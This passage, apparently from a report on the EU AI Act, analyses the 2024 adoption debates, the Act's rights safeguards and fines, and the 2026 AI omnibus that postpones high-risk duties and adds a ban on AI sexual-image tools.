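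López Aguilar said that all uses affecting fundamental rights were high-risk, but this describes an aim more than the law. The Act lists high-risk uses, and Article 6 exempts a listed system if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. The provider must document and register that conclusion, and cannot rely on the exemption if the system profiles people. These limits partly address Access Now's fear of self-regulation, because most software that ranks job applicants profiles them.

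Article 27 kept the impact assessment but required it of fewer users. Parliament had wanted nearly everyone who used a high-risk system to carry one out. The final text requires it of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, so a town hall that screens job applicants with AI has to assess the effect on their rights, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software on far more applicants does not. Benifei told the plenary that the assessment would be fundamental in getting the users of AI to do their part in reducing risks.

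Anyone who thinks somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision, and the agreed text drops the separate right to challenge the authority in court that Parliament had proposed. Remedies in other laws remain, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions because the Act amends the directive that governs them. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision taken using a high-risk system have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies to private companies too, so the applicant rejected by the supermarket can ask for an explanation. EU or national law may restrict the right.

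The Act includes the penalties López Aguilar wanted. A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether and to what extent public authorities can be fined. The threat of fines is therefore strongest for the technology giants López Aguilar repeatedly mentioned, and may not exist for the police forces that two of his main examples concerned.

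### Amnesty's criticism and the rapporteurs' defence

In Amnesty International's *EU* statement of 13 March, the day of the plenary vote, adviser Mher Hakobyan said that the law failed "to take basic human rights principles on board" and that the EU and its governments had put industry and law enforcement before people. Hakobyan objected that the Act did not ban the reckless use and export of "draconian" AI technologies, did not protect migrants, refugees and asylum seekers equally, and lacked proper provisions on accountability and transparency.

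The point about exports is correct. The Act stops a European company from selling a banned system in the EU, but not from selling one abroad. The point about migrants is also well founded. Border authorities may use emotion recognition, they register their systems in the closed part of the database, and the adopted text gave the EU's large migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply. The general verdict goes too far, because the Act forbids social scoring and the mass collection of face images and gives people a right to an explanation. In *Packed with loopholes*, the European Civic Forum, an association of civil society groups, came to the similar but narrower conclusion that the Act fails to protect civic space and the rule of law effectively.

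López Aguilar spoke the day before Amnesty issued its statement, but members raised the same objections in the debate and he did not answer them. The rapporteurs answered only in general terms. Benifei listed what Parliament had won, including bans on emotion recognition at work and on inferring people's ethnicity, religion or politics from biometric data. Tudorache asked whether citizens had the right safeguards against abuse by governments and answered "absolutely, yes". He said that Parliament had added prohibitions covering elections and migration, but the Act classes most AI systems in those fields as high-risk rather than prohibiting them.

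Other members gave fuller answers. Petar Vitanov said that any shortcomings in the law were the governments' fault, not the result of Parliament failing to fight. The comparison with the mandate largely supports him, but his answer does not defend the text. Lagodinsky did defend it, admitting that it was weaker than Parliament had wished but still much better than "an AI Wild West". That seems right for hiring software or chatbots, but it is less clear for the police, because EU law already allowed them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. Breyer feared that detailed rules for live recognition would lead governments to introduce it, and Cornelia Ernst said that the long list of exceptions had hollowed out Parliament's ban. Whether the Act restrains or encourages police use depends largely on how many member states pass the laws that the exceptions require.

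### The plenary vote and entry into force

The plenary adopted the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release. That was 24 more votes in favour and 18 more against than in the June 2023 vote on the mandate, with about half as many abstentions. According to Parliament's resolution, the new position replaces the amendments of June 2023, so Parliament's position no longer included the total ban on live identification that members had defended against the EPP nine months earlier.

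Lawyers and translators still had to check the text, and the Council approved it on 21 May. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Benifei had told the plenary that the bans would apply before the end of the year, but they applied from 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. Most duties for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026, but lawmakers later postponed that date.

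## 2024 to 2026: the safeguards after adoption

López Aguilar kept his seat in the European elections of June 2024, but in July LIBE elected Javier Zarzalejos of the EPP to replace him as chair. A year earlier, Zarzalejos had argued for letting police use live facial recognition in specific cases. Cavazzini stayed on as chair of IMCO. López Aguilar still sits on LIBE, the committees for constitutional affairs and development, and a special committee on protecting democracy from interference, according to MP of the Week's *Juan Fernando LÓPEZ AGUILAR* (2026), a profile that draws on Parliament's records. Members of IMCO and LIBE follow the Act's "implementation and enforcement" through a joint working group, according to the European Parliament's *IMCO-LIBE Working Group*.

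### The AI omnibus in the same two committees

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act as part of a package to simplify EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). IMCO and LIBE again handled the bill jointly, with Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, as LIBE's rapporteur. MP of the Week lists ten files on which López Aguilar has been a shadow rapporteur since the election. They include digital travel documents and the rule of law, but not this bill.

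The two committees adopted Parliament's position on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The plenary approved it on 26 March by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement with the Council's Cypriot presidency early on 7 May. The committees approved the agreement on 2 June by 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

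Parliament's plenary adopted the agreement on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The share of those taking part who voted in favour fell from 89 per cent in March to 65 per cent. The right-wing ECR and two far-right groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, accounted for 135 of the abstentions, according to the group totals in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The ECR had voted for Parliament's position in committee, though its negotiator, Piotr Müller, called that vote "a step forward, but only a partial one" in the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. By June, he thought the agreement did too little to simplify the rules.

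Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Patriots also tried to have the agreement rejected outright and lost by 468 votes to 135. The motion was odd for a group that wanted lighter rules, because without the agreement or a quick replacement, the original date would have stood and companies would have faced the high-risk duties within seven weeks.

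The Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, although both welcomed a new ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. In the vote, 35 of the 46 Greens who took part supported the agreement, while 31 of the 41 members of The Left opposed it.

The Council approved the text on 29 June at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it postponed.

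### What the omnibus postponed

The final text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) delays the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for the uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, credit, policing and migration, will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

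| Safeguard | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The bans adopted in 2024, with the conditions for live recognition by police | February 2025 |
| First rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at a deepfake | August 2026 |
| Complaints to a market surveillance authority | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI tools for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
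| High-risk duties in hiring, education, credit, policing and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Companies that sell AI generators must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Those with products on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

The postponed part of the Act includes duties for makers of AI systems, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, and the rules in Article 26 on searching recorded footage. Until December 2027, the Act therefore does not require police to get authorisation before they search a station's recordings for a suspect's face. National law may require authorisation, and EU data protection law still applies.

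Live recognition is different because its conditions are in Article 5 with the other bans. The omnibus did not change those conditions, so the police got no wider exceptions for live cameras, even though the EPP had gained the chair of LIBE.

It is less clear whether people can already use the right to an explanation. Article 86, which grants it, is outside the sections that the omnibus postponed, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rely on a high-risk system, and the article that defines those systems is in a postponed section. If a supermarket's software rejects a job applicant today and the applicant asks for an explanation, the supermarket can reply that its software does not legally count as high-risk yet.

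Some software could remain exempt from the high-risk duties long after the new dates. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. According to the omnibus, one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a hiring program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged. The Act as adopted sets a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but none for private employers. Software makers update their products often, so many may lose the exemption quickly, but the delay gives them sixteen more months to obtain it.

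### The ban on sexual images

Parliament and the Council added the ban after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date for both.

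A company may not sell a system intended for making such material. The Act now also bans a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse. The regulation's suggested measures include training the model to refuse requests and filtering what it produces. A company that has taken adequate measures does not break the ban just because one user gets around them, but it must respond when it learns of the problem.

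The ban on use applies only to someone who deliberately makes the prohibited material. The Act's definition of a "deployer" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban does not cover a teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph. Criminal law may still apply. The Act addresses such cases mainly through the company that supplied the tool, which risks the same fines as for any other banned practice.

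The regulation justifies the ban under the Charter, citing dignity, private life, equality between women and men, and the rights of the child. It also states that the ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but that the limits just described make this restriction proportionate.

### Sensitive data and supervision

An employer may need to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether hiring software discriminates against them. EU law forbids companies to process such data except in limited cases. The Act already allowed makers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to users of high-risk systems and to makers and users of other AI systems and models.

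The permission applies only when the processing is strictly necessary and artificial or anonymised data would be inadequate. Companies must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. These rules protect applicants' privacy reasonably well in principle, though more companies will now hold data that could do serious harm if it leaked. The timing is also awkward, because companies may already use sensitive data to look for bias, but makers of high-risk hiring software have no duty under the Act to look for it until December 2027.

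Other changes concern supervision. Makers who decide that a listed system is not high-risk must still register it, but they can now give less information. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority. They can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it.

The omnibus also strengthens the European AI Office, which López Aguilar had hoped would grow into an enforcement agency. The office becomes the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can carry out inspections and impose fines, but it remains part of the Commission. The ECR proposed an amendment requiring the Commission to keep records of its exchanges with major AI providers, but members rejected it in committee.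 Müller called it "a basic transparency safeguard", and his argument had merit because so much power was moving to the Commission.

### The argument over delay

The main argument for waiting is that companies do not yet have the technical standards they need. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and their makers to look for bias, but it does not specify which tests to run or what results are good enough. European standards bodies are supposed to specify this, and a company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards are late, and so are many of the national authorities that should supervise companies. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would raise costs without good reason. Parliament also wanted fixed new dates so that companies could plan.

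On the day before the Act's general application, de la Serna (2026) wrote in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that people now have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, but must wait for controls on software that can affect whether they get a job, a public benefit, a loan or a residence permit. Anabel Arias, who works on digital rights for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, told him that the Act regulates technology and, unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is not a framework for protecting rights.

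Arias's description hardly fits the Act's outright bans, but the objection to the delay is strong for safeguards that do not depend on technical standards. A maker may reasonably want to know how to measure bias before promising to control it. But a police force can ask a judge for permission without an engineering standard, and a town hall can consider how its hiring software might affect applicants. The lack of authorities is a better reason to delay the impact assessment, because the town hall has to notify an authority of the results, but lawmakers could have postponed the notification alone.

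People in hiring or migration procedures have some protection in the meantime. Data protection law, for example, restricts important decisions made entirely by a machine. It offers much less protection against software that ranks a hundred applicants for a manager who looks only at the first ten.

### López Aguilar's votes and statements

In the plenary vote of 16 June, 114 S&D members supported the omnibus, 4 opposed it, 11 abstained and 7 did not vote. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that French Socialists broke with the group's majority. Spanish members of all groups voted 41 to 5 in favour, with 10 abstentions. López Aguilar probably voted with the majority of his group, but neither these totals nor the committee totals show how he voted.

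His known remarks on AI and digital regulation since July 2024 are four short plenary speeches from late 2025, only one of which mentions AI by name. The small German party Partei des Fortschritts published them in a collection of speeches.

He gave three of the speeches on 25 November 2025. In a debate on protecting democracy, he supported more transparency about platforms' algorithms and said elections needed protection, including from AI. In another, on children's safety online, he cited the Charter's article on the rights of the child and called for EU rules on age verification.

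The third speech came closest to addressing the omnibus, which the Commission had proposed six days earlier. In a debate on the whole digital package, López Aguilar regretted that the achievements of the previous parliamentary term were being dismantled in the name of simplification and competitiveness. He argued that simplifying should not mean deregulating or giving in to pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration. His group had already warned the Commission about deregulation in a letter made public on 11 November, according to Agence Europe's *Social Democrats in European Parliament up in arms*.

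López Aguilar compared the worries about small companies with earlier predictions about the GDPR, which he said such companies had adopted successfully. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks small companies cannot cope with strict rules, but it does not address the missing standards. These matter more for the AI Act because its high-risk rules work largely like product-safety law. The speech also does not show how he would vote seven months later, since someone who opposed deregulation could reject the omnibus because it delayed protection, or accept it because it kept most of the duties and added a ban.

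On 15 December, he spoke again about the technology giants in a one-minute speech on the new American security strategy. He argued that Europe should enforce its laws against these companies, in court if necessary, rather than weaken its standards to appease Washington. He cited two cases that did not involve the AI Act, a fine of about 3 billion euros for Google and a Madrid court's order for Meta to pay about 480 million.
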